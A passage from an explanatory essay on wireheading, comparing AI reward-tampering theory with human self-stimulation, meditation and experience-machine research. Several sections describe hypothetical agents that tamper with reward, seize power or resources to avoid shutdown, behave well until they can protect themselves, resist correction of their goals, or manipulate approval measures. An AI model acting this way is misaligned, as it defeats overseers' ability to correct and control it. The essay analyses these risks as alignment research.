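His claim is narrower than his title. He expects intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward, much like Byrnes's weak drive. He guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices directly according to the reward that followed them. He also grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans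 to maximize reward, would wirehead, though he doubts that real systems will resemble it. He has since withdrawn an argument that assumed an agent would acquire other values before it learned about reward. A language model has already read about reward when its reinforcement learning begins.

Cohen responds to Turner's thesis in the Hear This Idea interview. He imagines an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what counts as success in each game, using something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. He thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and works only through real lives. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for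 people to have evolved to respond to them. A training algorithm with a world-model could generate such cases and prepare the agent for them.

The video game example does not show that an agent wants the reward signal. An agent that wants a high score has a motive to tamper with the scoreboard, but it may not care about the signal that the scoreboard sends to its learning process. Cohen's point about invented cases is more damaging to both Byrnes and Turner, who rely on the idea that an agent that has never tampered could not have learned how much reward tampering brings. An agent that trains on imagined experience could learn this without ever tampering. Byrnes allows, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, that a planner might simulate a plan, notice that its value function disagrees with its reward predictions, and change one to match the other. If the predictions covered tampering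 and the agent changed its values to match them, it could come to want to tamper just by thinking about tampering. Byrnes's indifference to cocaine suggests that people learn little in this way, but a designer could build an agent that learns a lot.

The danger also lasts longer in some agents than in others. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended acts only on the goals it already has, while people keep acquiring goals from feedback as they act. An artificial agent that learned continually could start to want its reward years after its designers last checked its goals.

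### The button and the wire

An agent can also want something that lies between the task and the reward signal. Byrnes imagines an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a button on the wall. A wire behind the wall carries the signal. Because presses come just before reward, the agent will probably come to want the button pressed, and will take control of it if possible. It may know that it could get the same reward by breaking open the wall and short-circuiting the wire. But that would be a bad plan by its present values, because it would ruin the button and make the agent stop caring about presses.

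This may seem unlikely to last as agents become more intelligent. A less intelligent agent might be content to watch a video of someone pressing the button, a more intelligent one would want the real button, and an even more intelligent one might trace its reward back along the wire. Byrnes answers that an agent that keeps learning would get no reward from the video and would lose interest in it. Merely understanding the wire would bring no reward either, so it need not make the agent want to use the wire. But this argument applies only to an agent that has not yet tried the wire.

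An agent that wants button presses can be as dangerous as one that wants the signal. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes warns that an agent that wants presses might torture people until they pressed the button. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who suggests that a robot that cares only about putting rubbish away might also seize the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. All three agents would take the button but treat the wire differently. The one that wants the signal would short-circuit it, the one that wants presses would leave it alone, and the one protecting its values might cut it.

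### A value function that predicts too well

Designers use reward to shape what an agent values, so they normally want its value function to predict reward accurately. Byrnes sees a dilemma in this. If the value function predicted reward perfectly, it would assign an enormous value to tampering with the reward signal, and the agent would do it. But if its predictions are imperfect, it is misaligned by definition, because inner misalignment means a mismatch between an agent's learned values and its reward function.

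The cleaning robot, which gets +1 for each piece of litter it drops into its bin, shows where prediction and intention part.

| Plan | Reward, and value according to a perfect predictor | Value the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Put eight pieces of litter in the bin | 8 | 8 |
| Put the same eight pieces in the bin ten times, tipping them out in between | 80 | 8 at most |
| Overwrite the reward with a million | 1,000,000 | 0 or less |

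Byrnes's solution is to judge each update to the value function by whether it brings the agent's values closer to what the designer intended. An update that raises the value of picking up litter is then good, but one that raises the value of "I will secretly hack into my own reward system" is bad, even though it makes the value function a better predictor. Raising the value of tipping out the bin is also bad, because doing so exploits a mistake in the reward function, although it doesn't alter the function itself.

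This removes the contradiction but does not give designers a method. The learning process receives the reward signal but not the designer's intention, so it will make the bad update whenever tampering brings a surprising reward. Byrnes says that designers still have to find a way to prevent that update, for example by limiting which desires the learning process can change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses other designs, in which the agent uses its current values to judge changes to its reward function.

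The perfect predictor is also an extreme case. An agent that has never tampered has to estimate the value of tampering by matching parts of the idea to more familiar ideas, and Byrnes considers this method very prone to error. A robot could therefore predict the reward from housework almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about tampering. The error might make tampering look worse than it is, which would protect the designer, but it could also make some other harmful plan look good.

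### Idle or dangerous

A wireheading AI might seem useless but harmless, like someone on a strong drug who just lies with closed eyes. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), recounts a similar early case. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could revise its own rules and goals to make discoveries. Lenat often left it running overnight and found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and had met its new goal by doing nothing. Tomasik similarly imagines a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a light bulb forever.

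Byrnes thinks this picture is partly right. The reward signal guides thought and planning, so an agent whose signal was stuck at a very high setting could not plan. He thinks the danger comes earlier, while the agent is still deciding what to do. An agent that is considering tampering can predict that people will notice, shut it down and repair the fault. It would get more reward by first making sure that they couldn't. It might seize control of its surroundings or the power grid, or build a "bodyguard AI" to defend it while it wireheads. Eurisko is weak evidence of how such an agent would behave, since nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it planned for his return.

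Cohen reaches the same conclusion in the Hear This Idea interview. An agent that only overwrote its reward could be switched off the next day, so this would be a poor way to get reward over the long run. He argues that an agent that wanted maximum reward forever would keep adding precautions. Raising its chance of a million years of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would give an expected gain of 0.0000009 × 1,000,000, or 0.9 years of maximum reward, and an agent that cares about nothing else has no better use for its effort. A popular version of the argument in The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an agent that wants all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around its camera and keep out asteroids, cosmic rays and humans who might interfere.

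The calculation changes if the agent cares less about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a million years of maximum reward are worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years, and the same precaution adds about 47 minutes. An agent that cared only about the next hour would have little reason to seize anything, but Cohen warns that such an agent might be able to break the clock that ends the hour. He also doubts that people could rely on other AI agents as guards. If each guard wanted its own reward, the most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them.

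He thinks a half-measure would be a poor plan for such an agent, because people would switch it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad. An agent with a strong drive and a long horizon might therefore work normally until it could protect itself, and its good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of what it wanted.

If an agent's drive for reward is weak, its behavior depends largely on its other aims. An agent that also cared about people would see the harm of seizing the power grid as a reason not to do it. A robot that cared only about clean floors and, a little, about its reward would have two reasons to resist being switched off, since it could neither clean nor collect reward afterwards.

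## What humans do when they can change their own feelings

Humans are a good test of these ideas because they know that they have feelings and can sometimes change them directly. A few people have used a dial to control an electrode in their own brain. Others have learned to raise activity in their brain's reward regions, or to reach intense pleasure by meditating. Many more have told researchers whether they would accept an imaginary machine or pill that would change how they feel. People who can change their feelings use the ability to very different degrees. One woman neglected her family to stimulate her brain all day, while one meditator often forgets that he can reach bliss.

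### Rats with a lever

*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes how the experimental work began by accident, when James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. He and Peter Milner quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, which it did energetically and persistently. An X-ray suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, close to the middle of the brain, though nobody confirmed this. In their 1954 study, one rat pressed a lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours.

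Rats will also choose brain stimulation over food and water, according to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*. In a 1965 experiment, Routtenberg and Lindy let rats press a lever for food for one hour a day, the only time they could eat. When the researchers added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation, some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing it that they ate too little to survive.

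A rat that starves this way had to choose within a single hour, and it presumably cannot predict that skipping today's meal will kill it next week, so it has not decided that stimulation is worth dying for. *Dopamine and Beyond* also describes a priming effect, in which a rat pursues stimulation more vigorously right after a strong dose, so some of its eagerness comes from the previous dose.

### Robert Heath's patients

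In the 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began stimulating the brains of people with schizophrenia. He thought the illness was a disorder of emotion and hoped to treat it by stimulating the regions that govern emotion. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that stimulating the septal area gave his patients pleasure but did little for their illness. His group had little experience implanting electrodes, and many early patients had complications such as infections and seizures. A few patients felt immediate relief from chronic pain. But *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that when another doctor, Gol, tried the same target in 1966, he controlled pain in only one of six patients.

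In 1963 Heath's group published an experiment modelled on the work with rats. They implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button that each activated one electrode. During the experiment, the researchers changed which electrodes the controls activated, and how strongly. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this as a clear case of mind control. The experiment is also poor evidence of what a person would choose for himself, because the man could choose whether to press but the researchers decided what pressing did.

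Another of Heath's patients from the same period, a man with epilepsy, wore a unit with several buttons connected to different parts of his brain. He most often pressed the one that stimulated his thalamus, although another felt better. The thalamic stimulation made him irritable because he felt on the verge of recalling a memory that he could not quite grasp, and he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus.

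Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reports that he had epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. In 1972 Heath tested whether pleasurable brain stimulation would encourage him to have sex with a female prostitute. When B-19 controlled the device himself, he pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a session and protested when staff disconnected him.

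Heath's experiment is ethically objectionable because it tried to change a sick man's sexual orientation. B-19 consented, but he depended on Heath's team for treatment of a life-threatening illness, so he was in a weak position to refuse. The ethical problem also weakens the evidence. Heath described B-19 as almost overwhelmed by euphoria, but Heath wanted the experiment to succeed, and no independent observer rated B-19's mood.

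### Patients with their own dial

A 48-year-old woman with severe chronic pain came closer to having free control of her own brain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that she had an electrode in her right thalamus and could adjust the current herself. Soon after the operation she noticed that the stimulation also felt erotic, most strongly when she left the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full power.

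At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. Turning the dial gave her a sore on her fingertip. According to the report, quoted in Mind Hacks, she "frequently tampered with the device" to get more current. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over two years she also began to have anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, and became almost completely inactive.

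Her case looks like an example of a strong wireheading drive. She discovered the erotic effect by accident, but she deliberately tampered with the device to try to get more current. At times, however, she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back each time. Someone who wanted stimulation above everything else would never have given up access, so her desire seems to have been overwhelming on some occasions and weaker on others. She may also have used the device partly for pain relief, its intended purpose.

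A 33-year-old man in Germany with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety behaved very differently. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described his case in 2012, and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells it. The man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region that receives dopamine and helps process reward. When he came to hospital for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his feelings on a ten-point scale.

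| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety | What the patient reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 | Little effect |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | A slight improvement |
| 4 | 10 | None | Like being high on drugs |
| 5 | Ecstatic, almost out of control | 7 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" |

They settled on 3 volts, which left him with roughly normal levels of happiness and anxiety and would not drain the $5,000 battery too fast. The next day he felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that good events should be able to lift a person's mood, which permanent rapture would prevent. The man accepted this and went home, but soon stopped coming to check-ups.

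This looks like a weak drive to wirehead. He had felt the maximum the day before, yet he asked for only a little more, and he did not refuse to leave without it. But he had spent only minutes at the highest settings, and the doctor held the controls. Portenoy's patient could turn her dial whenever she liked, so the two patients might have behaved differently as much because of access as because of desire.

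The location of the electrode also matters. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer treats depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that rats will press levers especially vigorously to activate. He told Nautilus that he had never seen mania-like excitement in these patients, and that too much current made them tingle as if they had drunk too much coffee. A rat's frantic pressing is therefore weak evidence of how good the current feels.

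### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the motivation to pursue it. The two usually occur together, but he has shown in rats that one can occur without the other. He measures liking by facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

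In one set of experiments, Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that process reward. The rats stopped eating, even with food in front of them, and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. But they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, so losing dopamine had removed their wanting without reducing their liking.

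Berridge and Elliot Valenstein did roughly the reverse in 1991. They stimulated rats in the hypothalamus, at sites where the current made them eat eagerly. While the current was on, the rats reacted to sugar with no more pleasure than usual and, if anything, showed more signs of disgust. This suggests that the current didn't make them eat by making food taste better.

This distinction offers another way to interpret the electrode patients' behavior. The man with epilepsy wanted a stimulation that irritated him. Portenoy's patient found hers pleasurable at first, but kept pursuing it as her anxiety grew. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have questioned whether even B-19 felt much pleasure. He reported sexual arousal and asked for more stimulation, but the published accounts don't quote him as saying that the current itself felt wonderful.

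It also makes "the human reward signal" ambiguous. The cleaning robot has one number that both measures success and trains the value function, but in a person at least three things could count as the reward signal: the signal that changes what the brain learns, the pull towards an action, and the felt pleasure. Learning can also occur without much wanting, as when 20 pulses a second changed what rats learned but did little to make them press a lever.

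People usually have a concept of pleasure, so they aim for pleasure when they plan to change their reward, but the tool they choose may act mainly on wanting. They could then pursue an experience more and more even though it feels no better than before. An artificial agent would face this risk only if its designers had also separated the quantity it plans for from the quantity that drives its choices.

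### Raising dopamine activity by thought

Neurofeedback, or training with a live display of one's own brain activity, is a gentler way to change one's feelings. In *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016) used it to train people to activate the ventral tegmental area, a small region deep in the brain that is a major source of dopamine. Participants lay in a scanner and tried to make themselves feel motivated for 20 seconds at a time. Some imagined a parent or coach urging them on, and others pictured their efforts paying off.

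At first their efforts did not reliably activate the region. The researchers then showed them a thermometer that rose and fell with the region's activity, and they learned which thoughts worked. They could still activate the region after the thermometer disappeared. Comparison groups that saw no feedback or false feedback did not learn to do this, nor did a group that trained on the nucleus accumbens instead.

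People motivate themselves every day, so the initial failure suggests that a person can have a concept such as "getting myself fired up", and act on it, without affecting the internal setting the concept seems to stand for. However, according to Duke Today's *Self-Motivation Can Help Tune Your Brain* (2016), the team had not tested whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

Other experiments conflict with this one. In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, 15 people saw true feedback and 17 saw inverted feedback, which moved in the opposite direction to their midbrain activity. Both groups could raise this activity before they saw any feedback. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* combined data from 59 people and compared their control before and after training, with the display switched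 off both times. On average, people trained on true feedback improved no more than people trained on inverted feedback, though individuals varied widely.

The Mental Elf's *Can positive expectations tune the immune system?* describes a larger trial in 2026 with more encouraging results. Lubianiker and colleagues trained 34 people to activate reward regions of the brain and 34 to activate other regions, while 17 received no training. Both trained groups learned to raise activity in their target regions. As training went on, sustained activity in the ventral tegmental area became more closely associated with thoughts of something good to come.

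Changing the region's activity does not necessarily change the feeling. *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults* describes a trial in which people at risk of gaming addiction practised lowering activity in the same region. They lowered it more than a comparison group that saw sham feedback, but cravings fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Taking part, or expecting to improve, may have been enough to reduce cravings. Participants in all these studies were following instructions, so the results show what people can do to themselves but provide little evidence of what they want to do.

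### Bliss without craving

Some people choose to produce pleasure by thought alone. Jhana is a sequence of eight states of deep concentration that Buddhists described more than 2,000 years ago, and the first few bring intense joy. Many modern teachers teach meditators to find a pleasant feeling, pay attention to it, and enjoy having it, which makes it stronger. This technique depends on a self-reflective concept, because the meditator attends to the feeling itself.

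Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, scanned a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice at rest and in the second to fifth jhanas, leaving out the first because it made his head move. The signal from his nucleus accumbens averaged 0.88 per cent higher across the four states than at rest. The rise came mostly from the second jhana, which he compared to "opening a birthday gift and getting exactly what you most wished for". Activity had fallen almost to its resting level by the third jhana and was lower still in the fifth.

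The researchers also considered whether the meditator had triggered the response indirectly, through rhythmic movement, which can bring on ecstatic states, or a happy memory, which can bring pleasure. But the brain areas for movement, sight and hearing were less active during the second jhana than at rest, which counts against both. The researchers suggest that he may have sustained a loop between two reward regions by repeatedly setting himself tiny tasks, such as noticing the end of each breath, and succeeding at them.

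His reward regions were only moderately active, although he reported extreme pleasure. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a modest signal feels stronger when most of the cortex is quiet. An equally good explanation is that the scanner recorded something other than pleasure. It measures changes in blood oxygen and cannot show how much dopamine a region receives. The data also come from one man who passed through each state once, so a single distraction could have altered the pattern.

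A later group study, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025), scanned 20 meditators who had practised for about 20,500 hours on average. It compared jhana with two ordinary tasks, counting backwards and recalling the past week. During jhana, activity was less synchronised within the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to represent pleasure, and within the substantia nigra, which contains dopamine neurons. This measures how closely activity at neighbouring points rises and falls together, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but it also doesn't support the idea that jhana works like an electrode in the reward system.

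How meditators use this ability is more telling than the scans. Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher, describes jhana as far more pleasurable than sex, yet he keeps up his job and social life. Astral Codex Ten's *Nick Cammarata on Jhana* says he even forgets that it is an option, and suggests that jhana might be intense liking with almost no wanting. Hagerty and colleagues write that meditators report no withdrawal symptoms when they stop, and reach the state with less effort over time, the opposite of the tolerance that drug users develop.

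In Asterisk's *Manufacturing Bliss*, a reporter describes reaching the first jhana within an hour of practice at a retreat run by the company Jhourney. After two days she found it sickly sweet and kept slipping into it against her will. It soon became milder, and within a few days she no longer found it especially interesting. Jhourney claims that 70 per cent of its participants succeed with fewer than 40 hours of practice.

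Another participant gave up after the retreat, partly because further progress would have taken two hours a day. *I did a jhana meditation retreat in 2024 with Jhourney* describes this person's conviction that good feelings should be a response to something real, and their feeling that producing joy on purpose was cheating. They had reached the first jhana for a moment at most, so they had barely experienced the reward they were refusing. One of the retreat's teachers reportedly said he meditated constantly and had no hobbies, though it is unclear whether bliss had displaced them or he never had any.

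These reports come from a few enthusiasts and curious visitors, who may differ from other people. Still, they are evidence that not everyone who can produce intense pleasure at will devotes their life to it.

### Choosing to feel bad

In 2008, the psychologist Maya Tamir, with James Gross and Christopher Mitchell, tested whether people ever choose an unpleasant feeling when a pleasant one is available, which they would never do if they mainly wanted pleasure. The researchers told some participants that they were about to play a violent computer game in which they had to kill enemies, and others that they would play a peaceful one in which they waited on restaurant customers. They then asked participants what they would like to do beforehand. The options included listening to music chosen to provoke anger, excitement or neither.

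Participants who expected to play the violent game were more interested in the angry music but no more interested in the exciting music, so they were not just looking for more energy. Their preference made sense, because when the researchers then induced different moods, anger improved performance in the violent game and made no difference in the peaceful one.

Here people use a concept of their own feelings to plan how to change them, as Byrnes describes, but the plan lowers their pleasure for the sake of another goal. A person might work up some anger before confronting a landlord, for example. The sacrifice in the experiment was only a few minutes of irritation before a game, and winning brings pleasure too. Showing that people weren't trading one pleasure for another would require a larger or longer sacrifice.

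In a later study of 2,324 students in eight countries, published in 2017, Tamir and her colleagues compared the emotions students felt with those they wanted to feel. Students were more satisfied with their lives when the two matched, even for unpleasant emotions such as anger or hatred. This is a correlation, so contented people may just be more willing to accept whatever they feel.

### Imaginary machines and real pills

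The best-known argument that people care about more than their feelings is the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), about a machine that could give a person any experience they wanted. The user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, living through a life they had chosen in advance and believing it was real. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has built for them.

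An agent with a strong drive for pleasure would connect to the experience machine at once. Most people say they would not, but Felipe De Brigard suspected that they were mainly reluctant to leave the life they knew. In 2010 he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside the machine, and to choose between staying and leaving. The table compares his results with those of two later surveys, by Dan Weijers in 2014 and by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in 2018.

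| Survey | Choice | Share choosing the artificial experience |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Connect to Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Connect to a similar machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay connected, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay connected, when real life is in prison | 87% |
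| De Brigard | Stay connected, when real life is that of a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |

In De Brigard's study, about half of the students chose to stay in the machine even when told they would be wealthy outside it. Nearly all of them should have chosen to leave if contact with reality mattered most, so attachment to a familiar life probably explains part of why people usually refuse to enter such a machine. But the result is little evidence of how much pleasure attracts people, because life inside the machine was just the student's ordinary life, and someone might stay for the friends they had made there.

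Weijers asked people to explain their answers and found that some had refused the machine for reasons the story rules out, such as fear that it would break. When he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life connected, a small majority favoured the machine. Hindriks and Douven's result suggests that the tank and electrodes also put people off. A pill that improved a person's overall functioning was even more popular. The surveys show that many people value something besides pleasure, but the share depends heavily on the wording.

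In four studies published in 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people how willing they were to take drugs to improve 19 traits, including reflexes, memory for facts, mood and kindness. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Many more would take a pill to learn languages easily than a pill to become kinder.

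Moral disapproval does not fully explain this reluctance. How acceptable people found an enhancement predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. When an advertising slogan presented a drug as a way to express one's true self rather than go beyond it, people were as interested in changing fundamental traits as in changing minor ones. They seem to have been protecting an idea of themselves, and accepted changes that appeared to fit it.

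### How strong the human drive is

Many people clearly have some desire to feel better directly, other things equal. They drink coffee and alcohol for their effects, and the German patient asked for a higher voltage. There is much less evidence for a strong drive. It comes mainly from Portenoy's patient, who nonetheless sometimes asked others to take the dial away, and perhaps from B-19.

The people surveyed had never used the machine, whereas the electrode patients had already felt the current. Byrnes's account predicts that directly experiencing a reward greatly increases the desire for it, as happens with cocaine. But the two groups were also in very different circumstances. Jhana meditators directly experience great pleasure without apparent craving, so experience alone is not enough to cause craving. A method may have to act on wanting as well as pleasure before it takes over someone's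 life.

The patients in every electrode case were ill, with chronic pain, depression, epilepsy or severe anxiety, so relief may have mattered more to them than to a healthy person, and they may have had less to give up. Doctors also tend to publish the strangest cases. Surgeons have implanted stimulators in well over 100,000 people, but mostly at sites that control movement, where current doesn't usually bring pleasure. Nobody can estimate from the published cases or the implant total how often free access to a reward region would lead to compulsion.

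The tools are also crude. An electrode affects many thousands of cells with different functions, so raising the current also gave one patient a racing heart and made another anxious. These side effects may have held people back more than a lack of desire did. None of these people could remove the side effects or choose what they would want the next day. Evolution may also have made humans unusually resistant to stimulating themselves. Hagerty and colleagues point out that animals that were good at it would have died out if they neglected food and mating. An artificial agent would not have this evolutionary history, and if it could set its own reward, it might find no setting too high.

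## How formal models of self-modifying agents judge a change to themselves

An agent that could rewrite its own goals would have to decide whether to judge the change by its current goals or by the goals it would have afterwards, a problem no electrode patient has faced. If a pill could make people love housework, someone who hates housework may see years of happily doing it as a waste of a life, although they would be delighted with those years if they took the pill.

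Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled agents that judge changes to themselves in different ways. Each agent has a utility function, which defines its goal by scoring what has happened so far between 0 and 1, and a policy, which picks its next action. A value function estimates how much utility the agent will get in the future. At each step, the agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. The model allows any change at any time. Real agents can make fewer changes, but an agent that would refuse every harmful change will also refuse the harmful ones it can actually make.

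### Present values or future values

Let V(u, π) be the total score that an agent expects from utility function u if it follows policy π:

V(u, π) = average of u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

Here u₀ is the score now, u₁ the score one step later, and γ the discount factor. Suppose a change would replace u with u′ and π with π′. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they value it:

- A hedonistic agent uses V(u′, π). It scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
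- An ignorant agent uses V(u, π). It scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now.
- A realistic agent uses V(u, π′). It also scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts how its changed self will behave.

Suppose a cleaning robot's utility function gives 0.8 for each step with a clean floor and 0.1 for each step with a dirty one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a constant score per step adds up to ten times that score. The robot could replace this function with one that always gives 1. We assume it would then stop cleaning, because cleaning would no longer affect its score.

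| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Refuses |

For a hedonistic agent, this change is the best possible choice in every situation. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, and the change reaches that limit. Even an agent that predicted its changed behaviour would still rate the change as best, because the new utility function assigns 1 to any behaviour. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess by typing its moves and discovers that the interface also accepts a command to set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic program would type the command and then only have to make sure that nobody reversed it. A realistic program would not type it, because its future self would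 then play worse chess.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself. It assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in how they alter the agent. A Mars rover that planned this way might drive into a rock and damage its own computer, because it would expect to drive just as well afterwards.

The theorem about realistic agents is more reassuring. If such an agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by that function. Every observation in the model has some chance of occurring, so a policy that would act badly after any one of them has a lower expected score than the current policy, and the agent will not adopt it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

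This result formalizes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent agents would try to preserve their goals. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proved a weaker version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, so a realistic agent is safe even if it breaks ties at random.

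A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function, even if they gave it the wrong one. It may also switch off its own exploration, because trying things at random lowers its expected utility. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it may prefer to stop learning.

Byrnes's planner is closest to a realistic agent, but surprising rewards change its values whether or not it approves. It can protect its values only by avoiding the experiences that would change them.

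### Predicting the reward box or using it

An agent can keep its utility function and still wirehead. A realistic agent whose utility function is "my reward" would keep that function and raise the reward. The chess program, for instance, might leave its own code alone and alter the chessboard program to reward lost games.

Daniel Dewey, an AI researcher, proposed a different kind of agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Suppose a box computes the cleaning robot's reward from the state of the floor, and the robot considers rewiring the box to output 1 forever. A reinforcement learner predicts the box's output under each plan and picks the plan with the highest output, so it rewires the box. Dewey's observation-utility agent instead uses the current box to score the future it predicts under each plan. The current box gives a dirty floor 0.1, even if a rewired box would output 1, so the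 agent keeps cleaning.

This design needs a component that can score futures before they happen. Byrnes's planner lacks one, so it has to rely on learned values, and it may have learned to value tampering.

Participants in the discussion of *Clarifying wireheading terminology* disagree about whether scoring plans with its current value model is enough to keep an agent from tampering. One argues that it is, since a robot that wants rubbish gone would see that smashing its camera leaves the rubbish where it is. Another replies that it depends on what the agent values. If engineers built a value function from the language model GPT-3, it might give a high score to typing a command that promised to make the agent feel amazingly good. The reply seems right. Scoring plans with present values stops an agent from tampering just because the reward would be high, but it does not stop an agent that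 already likes the idea of high reward.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes the reinforcement learner's incentive to rewire the box as the "easy problem" of wireheading. The "hard problem" arises when no box contains what the designers want, for example when they want the agent to satisfy a person. The agent then needs some measure of how much the person likes a plan, and it can usually manipulate the measure or the person. Demski also considers agents that choose each action for the approval it would get, rather than planning to collect approval later. These agents have less reason to manipulate anyone, but they depend on a learned model of human judgement and might lose out to agents that plan ahead.

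### The delusion box

An agent can also leave its reward function intact and falsify the function's inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device between an agent and the world that the agent can program to alter its own observations. They worked out what four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would do with it.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the delusion box |
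|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out theories about the world | Mostly leaves it alone, because its own inventions teach it little |

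The reinforcement learner does not have to be certain that the delusion box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without using the box, it will use it once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.6, that is about 71 per cent. It might use the box at a lower probability, because the calculation assumes that the learner would earn the maximum reward of 1 by doing its task in a world without the box.

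The goal-seeking agent shows a limit of Dewey's approach. It scores the future with a fixed function that it has no incentive to change, but the function depends only on observations, so false observations can produce a high score.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can already guarantee itself the maximum reward, so the only remaining threat to that reward is losing the code that programs the box. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a program that always takes the same useless action, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It also stays well informed, because it can falsify the reward without changing its other observations. The goal-seeker has to replace the observations themselves, so it loses some information about its environment.

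Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends a utility function that scores the agent's world-model instead of its observations. If a robot tapes a picture of a clean floor over its camera, its world-model still represents the real floor as dirty, and the utility function scores it as dirty. Hibbard compares this with his own choice not to become a methamphetamine addict, which he makes because his world-model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. The comparison fits the realistic agent just as well, since Hibbard is using his present values to judge how his changed self would live.

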